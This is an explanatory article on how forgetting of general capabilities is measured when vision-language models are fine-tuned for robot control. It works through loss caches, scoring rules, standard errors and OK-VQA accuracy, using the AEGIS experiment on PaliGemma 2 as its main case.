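# Measuring whether a fine-tuned model keeps its general capabilities

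## What forgetting means and how it is scored

Fine-tuning means training an already trained machine-learning model further on a narrower task or dataset. Developers use it to specialize a general model, for instance to control a robot or write hardware code. The fine-tuned model often does worse than the original on other tasks. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is fast and nearly total. Retention is the performance on earlier abilities that survives fine-tuning. The measured amount of forgetting can change a great deal with the choice of test, the scoring rule and the earlier model used for comparison.

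### Pre-training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training shows the network examples and gradually adjusts the weights to make the correct outputs more probable. Pre-training is the long first stage, which uses broad data. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training on narrower data.

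PaliGemma, an open model from Google, is an example of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Its image encoder, with 400 million parameters, converts the picture into a sequence of vectors. A language model with 2 billion parameters then takes these vectors and the question as input and generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024, *PaliGemma*). Sanseviero and Steiner (2025), in *Introducing PaliGemma 2 mix*, gave a successor model a picture of a cow next to a warning sign and asked where the cow was standing, and it answered "beach". Answering questions about images is called visual question answering, or VQA. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements.

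PaliGemma's main pre-training stage ran through a billion examples of captioning, reading text in images, answering questions and finding objects. Beyer and colleagues then fine-tuned the result separately on more than 30 benchmarks, adjusting all the weights each time. That is full fine-tuning. The common cheaper alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, sets out the arithmetic for one layer, which in simpler notation is

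$$y = Wx + BAx$$

Here $W$ is the original weight matrix, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. $A$ is $r \times d$ and $B$ is $k \times r$, with $r$ much smaller than $k$ or $d$. For a layer with $k = d = 2048$ and $r = 16$, full fine-tuning adjusts about 4.2 million numbers and LoRA about 66,000. $B$ usually starts at zero, which makes the added term zero, so the model is identical to the original when training begins.

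LoRA can make a model forget even though it never changes $W$, because the model computes its answers with $W + BA$, and a poorly placed $BA$ can damage an old skill just as a change to $W$ can. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small language model on mathematical text and found that LoRA both learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They ran each method once, at the same small learning rate (the size of each training step), so the result shows that LoRA can forget but is weak evidence that it generally forgets more than full fine-tuning.

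### Why new training changes old answers

A network uses the same weights for different skills, such as answering a question about a photograph and computing a robot's next movement. The fine-tuning objective measures errors only on the new examples, so training makes weight changes that reduce those errors regardless of their effect on other skills.

Marek and colleagues view forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data. In a clear example, they trained a 2-million-parameter language model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When they mixed in practice examples that the model had generated before each switch, the forgetting disappeared. So the model had capacity for all four skills, but ordinary training did nothing to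 preserve the old ones. By contrast, a 6-million-parameter model that they pre-trained on 100 billion tokens had so little capacity left that it could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

Forgetting can also start in the last layer of a language model. This layer holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and every training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others. A token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data is never the correct one, so training directly lowers its score at every step. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces forgetting to these rows. Changing one optimiser setting for the output layer alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven training set-ups. Editing the same rows after training recovered less than 5%, so the damage is evidently not confined to them.

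### Cross-entropy and accuracy

Most of the measurements in this field come down to two scores. The first is cross-entropy on the tokens of the correct answer, usually just called the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt (for VQA, the image and the question), $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the correct answer, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Lower is better. With the natural logarithm, the loss on a one-token answer is 0.105 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5, and 4.605 at 0.01. The held-out loss is the average of this loss over examples not used in training. The sum leaves out the question's tokens. Beyer and colleagues trained PaliGemma the same way, after finding that including those tokens in the loss made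 average performance worse.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Unlike the loss, it requires the model to generate its own answer without being given the correct earlier tokens, and it requires a rule for what counts as correct. An exact-match rule, for example, would mark "on the beach" wrong if the answer key has "beach".

Forgetting is then a difference between two models on the same test:

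$$F_{\text{acc}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{ft}} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{loss}} = L_{\text{ft}} - L_{\text{ref}}$$

The subscript "ft" marks the fine-tuned model and "ref" the reference model, whose score counts as zero forgetting. The loss formula subtracts in the opposite order because a higher loss is worse, so a positive number always means forgetting and a negative one means improvement. The reference is usually the checkpoint (the saved weights) from which fine-tuning began, though some studies use another model and get a different figure. $F_{\text{acc}}$ measures the net change, so it is zero if the fine-tuned model misses ten questions the reference got right and correctly answers ten the reference missed.

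The two versions of $F$ can disagree badly. Take an invented test of 100 questions with one-token answers, on which fine-tuning has made the model less sure of itself:

| Questions | Probability of the correct answer, before | After | Top-ranked answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0.90 | 0.45 | still the correct one (best rival: 0.30) |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | now a wrong one (0.45) |
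| 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | wrong, as before |

The average loss rises from 0.545 to 1.242, so $F_{\text{loss}}$ is 0.697, while accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%. Halving the correct answer's probability always adds $\log 2$, or 0.693, to the loss on that question, but accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable, which happened once. Conversely, on a question with two close candidates, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 in the correct answer's probability flips the model's answer but adds only 0.04 to the loss.

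Which figure matters depends on how people will use the model. The change in the table would barely affect someone who always takes the top-ranked answer. But if the model draws its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chat products often do, the share of correct answers would drop from 74% to about 37%.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A test is in-distribution if its examples resemble a given body of training data and out-of-distribution if they do not. A fine-tuned model has at least two bodies of training data, one from pretraining and one from fine-tuning, so both terms are ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

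In *AEGIS*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned a PaliGemma 2 model on LIBERO, a collection of robot-manipulation tasks. Ordinary photographs with questions about them are out-of-distribution for that robot data, but the model had seen similar material before. The model card for Google's *paligemma2-3b-mix-448*, a close relative of the checkpoint Singh used, lists automatically generated questions and answers about images among the pre-training data. According to the card, developers also tuned the "mix" versions on academic tasks that include question answering. Singh accordingly treats VQA v2, a standard set of questions about images, as a sample of what the model had seen in pre-training. That slightly overstates the match. VQA v2 resembles the pre-training data but isn't part of it, because Google kept its benchmark datasets and their images out of the pre-training mixture.

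If the robot model still scores well on questions about photographs, it has retained a skill that it was trained on extensively before fine-tuning. That is worth knowing, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would handle material that is new to every stage of its training.

### From 1989 to the first multimodal tests

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of forgetting in neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by round 15. People also forget a first list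 after learning a second, but gradually. French's review attributes the network's forgetting to its single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

These early studies used a strict test of recall, counting an old item as forgotten unless the network's output came close enough to the original answer. Other researchers soon proposed measuring "savings" by how long a network takes to relearn what it has lost. Networks that had apparently lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

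Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) later examined the network's internals directly in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The deleted expansions' share of the output soon fell from one half to near zero. Internally, however, the models still represented deleted and surviving expansions as equivalent, and they could still interpret the deleted ones in the input. That ability decayed too, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A model pre-trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. Forgetting, defined above as a fall in performance, can therefore occur long before a model loses the underlying knowledge.

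*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) presented EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), an early systematic test of forgetting in models that combine images and text. EMT treated each model as an image classifier. The prompt asked for the object or number in a picture and listed the permitted labels, and a second language model, GPT-3.5, judged whether the reply matched the true label. The pictures came from four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and miniImagenet (100 classes).

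They first compared existing multimodal models with the image encoders inside them. Nearly all the models scored lower than their encoders. On CIFAR-10, the encoder CLIP scored 95.39% without training on that dataset, while LLaVA-7b, a chat model built on the same encoder, scored 56.71%. It is doubtful whether this gap is forgetting in the sense used here, because CLIP chooses the best-fitting label from a list, whereas LLaVA has to write a reply, and nobody had shown that LLaVA could ever do the task better.

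The second experiment has a proper reference. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7b on one dataset at a time and tested it on all four. They trained either the small adapter layer between encoder and language model, or that layer together with the language model through LoRA. These are some of the accuracies after three passes through the data, in percent:

| Fine-tuned on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
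|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (reference) | 56.96 | 56.71 | 34.53 | 14.12 |
| MNIST, adapter only | 98.03 | 9.26 | 9.96 | 6.14 |
| MNIST, with LoRA | 99.71 | 7.03 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, adapter only | 17.10 | 92.23 | 36.24 | 30.76 |
| CIFAR-10, with LoRA | 2.80 | 94.59 | 3.06 | 17.90 |

Scores on the dataset used for fine-tuning are inflated because the test pictures came from the training data. The other columns don't have that problem, and they show large losses and a few gains. The results also depended on the length of fine-tuning. After one pass of adapter training on CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 56.71% to 64.54%, but after three passes it was down to 31.54%. Zhai and colleagues concluded that moderate fine-tuning can help on related datasets and that excessive fine-tuning causes forgetting.

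Many of the wrong replies were oddly worded. For example, a model fine-tuned on digits replied "The airplane is 8" when shown an aeroplane. GPT-3.5 reasonably marked this as wrong. Zhai and colleagues then scored the replies a second way, using CLIP to find the label whose text was closest to the reply. The LoRA model fine-tuned on MNIST now scored 61.95% on CIFAR-10 instead of 7.03%. The reference model scored 68.10% under the same rule, so $F_{\text{acc}}$ shrank from about 50 points to about 6. For the model with only its adapter trained, a loss of 47 points became a gain of 13.

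Even under the gentler rule, the LoRA model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell from 44.87% to 6.06% on CIFAR-100. But Zhai and colleagues found that a model with this training labelled 95% of the French bulldogs in miniImagenet "dog" and 75% of the aircraft carriers "ship". It could still distinguish the pictures well enough, but it labelled them with the ten CIFAR-10 class names it had last been trained on.

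## A cache of 100 questions: held-out loss during robot fine-tuning

One of Zhai and colleagues' models improved on a related dataset after one pass of training but scored well below its starting point after three. Scoring the model only before and after fine-tuning would have missed the early gain. Tracking forgetting during training requires a test that takes little enough compute to repeat many times. One such test uses a loss cache, a small fixed set of held-out examples that researchers store before training and use to measure the model's loss at regular intervals.

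Singh's AEGIS experiment, first published in April 2026 and later revised, used a cache of 100 VQA v2 questions. Singh trained PaliGemma2-3B-Mix on LIBERO robot data for 1,500 steps with each of four methods and measured the loss on the cached questions every 20 steps. One method roughly doubled the loss, another raised it by about a third, and the other two left it close to its starting value.

### Scoring the same questions 75 times

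The first step is to choose the 100 questions and store each one with its image and correct answer. Every prompt uses PaliGemma 2's usual format for this task, which consists of the words "answer en", the image and the question.

Singh then scored the model on the stored answers before any robot training. The average cross-entropy was about 0.392, which is $L_{\text{ref}}$ for the whole experiment. After every 20 steps of robot training, Singh ran the same images, prompts and answer tokens through the updated model. Singh never trained the model on the cached questions, and the training data contained no other VQA questions.

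The prompts and answers need to stay identical because the loss depends on both. If the stored answer changed from "beach" to "on the beach", the loss would change even with the same weights. With everything else fixed, any change in the loss has to come from a change in the model.

Scoring the cache takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. The 75 readings take a total of 7,500 passes through the model, while the training run processes 12,000 robot examples. Each robot example also requires computing weight changes, which takes more compute than a pass. Scoring 5,000 questions equally often would take 375,000 passes.

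Scoring probabilities also reduces noise, because a model that samples its answers at random gets a different score each time it attempts the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using probabilities wherever the test allows it. In its worked example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question.

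The cache covers only one prompt format and supplies the correct answer, so a model could keep a low loss on it and still respond badly to a question worded differently.

### The four training conditions

A robot needs continuous movements, which a vision-language model doesn't normally output. Singh therefore attached an "action expert", a separate four-layer network that takes the vision-language model's final-layer outputs and produces movements. It learns by flow matching, in which it is trained to turn random noise into a recorded movement. The training error is a squared difference between numbers. Its gradient, the direction in which each weight should change to reduce the error, can flow back from the action expert into the vision-language model and alter it. The four conditions differ mainly in what happens to this gradient. The image encoder stayed fixed in all of them.

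Naive fine-tuning lets the gradient change all the weights of the language model and the small layer that connects it to the image encoder. LoRA applies the same gradient to added rank-16 matrices. The stop-gradient condition blocks this gradient from reaching the vision-language model, which instead learns to predict the robot's movements as a sequence of tokens, using cross-entropy. This is much closer to how the model was originally trained.

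AEGIS, the method Singh proposes, edits the gradient. Before training, Singh ran 3,000 VQA v2 examples through the model and recorded the mean and variance of the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) in each layer. These statistics are the "anchor". At every training step AEGIS computes two gradients for each layer: $g_{\text{task}}$, which improves the robot's movements, and $g_{\text{anchor}}$, which would bring the layer's activations back towards the stored statistics. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that their dot product is negative, AEGIS removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

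$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{anchor}}}{\lVert g_{\text{anchor}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{anchor}}$$

Otherwise it leaves the task gradient unchanged. On average, about half the layers needed this correction at each step, and the correction removed only 0.62% of the gradient's squared length. Training took about 40% longer as a result.

The table gives the learning rate for the vision-language model in each condition. The action expert had a rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$ throughout.

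| Condition | What trains the vision-language model | Learning rate | Loss on the cache (start: about 0.392) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | movement error, all language-model weights | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.776 at the end |
| LoRA | movement error, added matrices only | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.512 at the end |
| AEGIS | movement error, conflicting part removed | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | flat, lowest reading 0.374 |
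| Stop-gradient | cross-entropy on movement tokens | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | flat or slightly falling |

In the notation of the previous section, $F_{\text{loss}}$ is 0.384 for naive fine-tuning and 0.120 for LoRA. A loss of $L$ means that the correct answer tokens have a geometric mean probability of $e^{-L}$. This probability was 0.68 before training, 0.46 after naive fine-tuning, and 0.60 after fine-tuning with LoRA.

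The stop-gradient result is hard to interpret because that condition differs from naive fine-tuning in three ways. It stops the movement error from updating the vision-language model, gives that model a different task, and trains it at a quarter of the learning rate. The smaller learning rate alone would probably slow forgetting, since at a rate of zero the held-out loss curve would be flat.

A rough calculation suggests that the learning rate isn't the whole explanation. The stop-gradient model's learning rates, added up over all its steps, equal those of roughly 400 steps of naive training, and the naive model's loss had already passed 0.50 by step 300. But weights don't move in simple proportion to the learning rate, so only a stop-gradient run at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ would settle the question. A flat curve on the cache also doesn't rule out small drops in accuracy on other tests. The stop-gradient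 model still lost about half a percentage point on OK-VQA, a separate test in the same experiment.

A flat curve is also less impressive if the model has learned little about the robot. AEGIS's movement error fell about as fast as in naive fine-tuning, while the stop-gradient model's remained higher. Singh measured these errors on recorded movements and did not test whether any of the models could complete a task in a simulator.

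### Sampling error with 100 items

The 100 questions stand in for all the questions of this kind that someone might ask. Another 100 would have given a somewhat different loss. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which Miller gives as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the score on one question and $n$ is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

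The variance depends on how the loss is spread over the questions, which can't be determined from the average. In the following example, the averages match Singh's starting loss and the final loss for LoRA, but the individual values are invented. They follow a common pattern in which the loss is low on most questions and very high on a few.

| Questions | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
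| 70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 3.02 | +0.45 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.512 | +0.120 |

The standard error of the loss before training is 0.075, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.54. The interval is wide because the ten hard questions contribute about two thirds of the total loss, and another sample of 100 might easily contain six or fourteen hard questions. The final loss of 0.512 falls inside this interval.

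If the two losses had come from two different sets of 100 questions, the standard errors would combine as $\sqrt{0.075^2 + 0.087^2}$, or 0.115. The 95% interval for the change would then run from −0.11 to 0.35, so the result would be compatible with no forgetting.

But the cache contains the same questions before and after. Each question can therefore serve as its own comparison, and what matters is the variance of the changes in the last column:

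$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})}{n}}$$

This comes to 0.013, about a ninth of the unpaired figure. The interval for the change is now 0.095 to 0.145, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because a question that is hard before training is usually still hard afterwards. A sample with too many hard questions raises both losses, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the excess.

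*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the effect of pairing on real training curves. Two models started from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher than the other at every later point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. When Wang resampled the tasks without pairing, the difference was not meaningful. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

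Pairing does not guarantee a small standard error, though. Suppose the loss rose by 4 on just three questions and did not change on the other 97, giving the same average rise of 0.120. A rise of 4 means, for example, that the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.90 to below 0.02. In this case the paired standard error would be 0.069, and the interval would include zero again. Mild damage across many questions and severe damage to a few can give the same average, so the losses on individual questions are needed to tell them apart. Storing these losses for all 75 readings takes only 7,500 numbers per condition.

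The result for naive fine-tuning is more certain. Its loss rose by 0.384, and the paired interval would include zero only if about three questions accounted for all of that increase. The probability of the correct answer on each would have to fall by a factor of more than 300,000, which is very unlikely, so 100 questions are enough to establish that the naive model got worse on questions of this kind. The LoRA increase is probably real too, especially since the loss climbed steadily over many readings, but its size is less certain. The cache can't rank AEGIS against the stop-gradient condition, because both stayed near the starting value.

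Wang explains why we can't judge the uncertainty from the smoothness of the curve. Every reading uses the same questions, so only the model can make the curve fluctuate. Error from the choice of questions affects all 75 readings together and may leave the curve perfectly smooth.

Related questions further reduce the information in a cache. VQA v2 often has several questions about one picture, and a model that misreads the picture may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. A cache of 100 questions should therefore use 100 different pictures. A larger cache would also help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Neither step accounts for the variation between training runs with different seeds.

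### The lowest reading and the last one

Singh reports the loss at the end of training for naive fine-tuning and LoRA, but the lowest loss during the run for AEGIS, which is 0.374. That is below the starting value of 0.392, which might suggest that robot training slightly improved the model's answers to questions about photographs.

The lowest of many noisy readings tends to be low by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* sets out the mathematics for the mirror-image case, in which a company tests several equally good chat models on a public leaderboard and keeps the highest score. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best of $N$ readings with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds the true value by about

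$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

on average. For 75 readings this gives $2.9\sigma$. The formula is an upper bound, and the exact figure for independent, normally distributed readings is about $2.4\sigma$. By symmetry, the lowest reading falls short of the true value by the same amount.

The relevant noise here is the variation from one reading to the next. Each step adjusts the weights using only eight robot examples, which pushes the loss on the cache slightly up or down. If this variation had a standard deviation of 0.0075, or 2% of the loss, the expected minimum of 75 independent readings would be 0.374 even if the model's true loss stayed at 0.392. Readings 20 steps apart are not fully independent, because the weights change only a little in between. If the 75 readings were equivalent to only 15 independent ones, a standard deviation of about 0.010, which is still small, would give the same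 expected minimum.

The dip is also so small that a single question could account for all of it, if the average gives each question equal weight. The probability the model assigns to that question's correct answer would need to rise from 1% to 6%, and the model would most likely still get the question wrong.

A more basic problem with using the minimum to measure forgetting is that it can never be higher than the starting loss, if the reading before training counts. The naive run's minimum is therefore at most 0.392, even though its loss ended at 0.776. LoRA's minimum would also show no forgetting, since its loss barely moved for about the first 200 steps. Singh's observation that AEGIS's loss stayed flat throughout training is better evidence for the method. Its final loss would be a figure to compare directly with 0.776 and 0.512.

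Comparing one method's best result with another's typical result can make the first look better when there is no difference between them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two equally good systems, one of which had more attempts from which to take its best result. When the same questions were used both to pick the best attempt and to report its score, the system with more attempts won 71–88% of the time. Its score was inflated by 1.5 percentage points with three attempts and by 4.0 with fifty.

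This matters most when developers use a small test to decide which checkpoint to keep. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes choosing checkpoints with 36 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about 16 points either way around an accuracy of 50%. When the team scored the models on 500 samples, the peaks shrank by 7–11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints turned out to be smaller than the noise. One broader finding, about which version of the training method was best in its family, still held. A simple safeguard is to select a checkpoint with one set of questions and report its loss on another.

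The last reading has some noise, but it doesn't have this downward bias. Averaging the last few readings is better still if the curve is roughly level by then. In Wang's comparison of two training curves, averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the paired difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that benchmarks with a large spread over the final checkpoints of a run also had a large spread over the whole run, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). So an experimenter could estimate the wobble from the spread of the last few readings, without further training. On a curve that is still rising steeply, like the naive model's, the same calculation would count the trend as noise.

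### An anchor from the same dataset

The AEGIS condition has an advantage over the other three because Singh computed its anchor from VQA v2, which is also the source of the cache. AEGIS therefore works to keep the model's activations close to their original pattern on the same kind of data that the cache contains.

This is much less serious than training on the test questions. The anchor contains only means and variances for each layer and doesn't record which answer belongs to which picture, so the model can't memorise anything from it. But the 100 cached questions are in-distribution for the anchor, even if none of them are among its 3,000 examples. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that AEGIS preserves what its anchor represents, but weaker evidence about skills that look different inside the network, such as reading a chart or writing a long description.

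Computing the anchor from a different dataset, such as image captions, would test this. If the loss on VQA v2 questions still stayed flat, the protection would look general. If it rose, the close match between anchor and cache would explain part of the original result.

### When to stop measuring

The first version of the paper described the naive model as still getting worse when training ended at 1,500 steps. Its loss was 0.776 at that point and might have risen much further with more training.

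The later version defends its 1,500-step run as long enough to capture the complete transition to robot control. It calls this kind of collapse an early-phase shock, citing McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work. It leaves runs of more than 50,000 steps, with tests in a robot simulator, to future work.

Singh's curves fit the idea of an early shock rather poorly. The naive model's loss passed 0.50 by step 300. If it was about 0.50 then, over 70% of the total increase came later. The rise slowed from about 0.036 per hundred steps to 0.023, but it was still far from levelling off. LoRA shows even less sign of an early shock. Its loss held steady for about 200 steps and then climbed until the end, so anyone who stopped the experiment at step 200 would have concluded that LoRA prevents forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen's network did collapse within a few rounds of training, but it was tiny and learned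 17 sums at a time, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a 3-billion-parameter model will behave.

The same question applies to AEGIS. A flat curve over 1,500 steps doesn't rule out a slow drift that would matter after 50,000, especially if, as Singh argues, even a very small conflicting part of the gradient does damage by accumulating. Extrapolating the curves won't settle this, because the result depends on whether one assumes a straight line, a power law or a curve that levels off.

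A model can also recover some of its general capabilities during longer robot training. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 16.5 million examples, over a thousand times as many as Singh used. Its accuracy on visual question answering fell and fluctuated early on, then partly recovered, ending between 0.6 and 6.3 percentage points below the starting scores on four tests. But Guo and colleagues mixed 1.55 million general image-and-text examples into the training data, so the model kept training on question answering throughout, and they lowered the learning rate as training went on. Singh's naive model trained without such examples, and its learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so there is little reason to expect the same recovery from it.

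## OK-VQA as the out-of-distribution test in the same experiment

Singh also gave the original model and the four fine-tuned ones 5,000 questions from OK-VQA and scored the answers they generated. This tested whether the models still generated the right answers and how well they handled a different kind of question, neither of which the loss on 100 VQA v2 questions shows. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points for the naive model, whose VQA v2 loss had nearly doubled, and by about half a point for the stop-gradient model, whose loss had not risen.

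### Questions that need outside knowledge

In *OK-VQA* (Outside Knowledge VQA), Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) set out to write questions that nobody could answer from the picture alone. Most existing questions were much easier. Crowd workers had estimated how old a person would need to be to answer each of 10,000 questions from the original VQA dataset, and for more than 78% the estimate was ten or younger. A typical OK-VQA question asks which American president is associated with the teddy bear in the picture. The answer is Teddy Roosevelt, which a person can't work out from the picture without already knowing the connection.

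The photographs are a random selection from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Crowd workers wrote a question about each picture. They were told to write questions that would fool a "smart robot" and require outside knowledge, and not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something there were. Five other workers then answered each question.

Many of the questions were poor, so Marino and colleagues checked all 86,700 by hand and kept 34,921. They then limited how many questions could share the same most common answer, because otherwise a model could do well by always guessing "winter" for a snowy scene. They also dropped questions on which no two workers agreed. This left 14,055 questions, with 9,009 for training and 5,046 for testing. If Singh's 5,000 questions came from the test split, they make up nearly all of it.

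Answering an OK-VQA question correctly requires both understanding the image and knowing facts that aren't in it. In 2019, a system given only the question scored 14.93%, and the best system given both the question and the image scored 27.84%, while the best result on standard VQA was 72.41%. A drop in a model's OK-VQA score could therefore mean that it reads images less well or that it recalls fewer facts. Singh kept the image encoder fixed, so any damage must be in the language model or the layer connecting it to the encoder, but we can't tell which from the score.

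### How the scoring works

OK-VQA uses the standard VQA accuracy formula, which gives partial credit for an answer that only a few people gave:

$$\text{score}(a) = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{3}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer and $m$ is how many of the ten human answers match it. OK-VQA has only five human answers per question, so Marino and colleagues count each one twice. They also reduce words to their stems, so that "ski" and "skiing" match.

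One of their questions asks how many chromosomes humans have. It is ambiguous because humans have 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs, and the workers gave both numbers. Suppose four of the five wrote "46" and one wrote "23". A model that answers "46" has $m = 8$ and scores 1, one that answers "23" has $m = 2$ and scores 2/3, and one that answers "48" scores 0. The official scoring code leaves out each of the ten answers in turn and averages the results, which lowers the score for "23" from 0.67 to 0.6. A model's accuracy is its average score over all the questions.

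An answer gets full credit if at least two workers gave it. At least two workers agreed on every question kept after filtering, so a perfect score is possible in principle.

### Accuracy beside the loss

The table shows the OK-VQA results next to the loss on the 100 cached VQA v2 questions. Singh also reports "any match", presumably the share of questions on which at least one worker gave the model's answer.

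| Condition | Loss on the cache | OK-VQA accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Any match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robot training (reference) | 0.392 | 60.15 | | 65.22 |
| Naive | 0.776 | 57.36 | −2.79 | 62.34 |
| LoRA | rising steadily after about 200 steps | 59.32 | −0.83 | 64.44 |
| Stop-gradient | flat or slightly falling | 59.61 | −0.54 | 64.72 |
| AEGIS | flat | 60.23 | +0.08 | 65.34 |

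Naive fine-tuning did the most damage by both measures, and LoRA the next most, but the damage looks much larger in the loss than in the accuracy. The naive model's loss rose by 98%, while its accuracy fell by 2.79 points, or less than 5% of the starting score. On 5,000 questions, that drop is a net loss equivalent to full credit on about 140. The stop-gradient model lost the equivalent of 27 questions, and AEGIS gained the equivalent of four.

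The any-match column shows that the share of questions on which the naive model's answer matched no worker's rose from 34.8% to 37.7%. The share on which it matched exactly one worker's, which can be calculated from the two scores, barely changed. So accuracy fell mainly because the model gave more answers that no worker had given, not because it shifted towards less popular ones.

### How the loss can double while accuracy barely falls

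The percentages are hard to compare. The loss rose by 0.384, which is 98% of its starting value of 0.392 but would be only 19% of a starting value of 2. The starting loss was low because the original model already gave most of the correct answers a high probability. Accuracy also can't fall by more than 60.15 points, whereas the loss has no upper limit.

The loss can also rise sharply while almost every answer stays the same, as in the invented 100-question test in the first section. For instance, dividing all of a model's internal scores by three would make it less confident without changing any top-ranked answer. If robot training had done only this to the naive model, its accuracy would not have changed.

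An experimenter could check for this by dividing all the fine-tuned model's scores by the single number that gives the lowest loss on some held-out questions, then measuring the loss on the cache again. If most of the increase disappears, the model had mainly become overconfident or underconfident. If the increase remains, the damage affects which answers the model ranks highest.

Wording is another possible cause. The loss depends on the exact tokens of the stored answer, so it rises if the model has started to favour "Yes" over "yes". The official VQA scoring code ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles, so it would score both answers the same. Naive fine-tuning could plausibly cause this kind of drift, since the model trained for 1,500 steps without any training signal about text.

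Singh reports loss on VQA v2 and accuracy on OK-VQA, so the comparison changes both the measure and the test. The earlier explanations would all work even if both scores came from the same questions. The naive model may have lost more accuracy on VQA v2 than on OK-VQA, or less. Accuracy on the 100 cached questions wouldn't settle this, since its standard error would be around four points. Measuring loss on OK-VQA would be more useful and would take only one extra pass per question with each model.

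The difference between the tests matters most for the stop-gradient model. Its loss on VQA v2 could hold steady while its performance on OK-VQA really declined, because recalling which president gave his name to a toy is a different skill from naming the colour of a bowl. Even on a single test, a model could lower its average loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, while starting to get a few borderline questions wrong. But a fall of 0.54 points is small enough that chance might explain it.

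### What a bootstrap can measure

Singh describes AEGIS's score as matching the original model's within statistical noise. One way to estimate such noise is a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test by resampling the existing questions. Each resample consists of 5,000 random draws from the 5,000 questions. Each question goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Accuracy therefore varies slightly from one resample to the next, and its standard deviation across many resamples estimates the standard error.

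The result should be close to what the ordinary formula gives. With the reference model's mix of full, partial and zero credit, the standard error is about 0.64 points, so the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 58.9% to 61.4%. Every model except the naive one scores within that interval. OK-VQA has almost as many pictures (14,031) as questions, so it needs little correction for questions that share a picture, though VQA v2 may need more.

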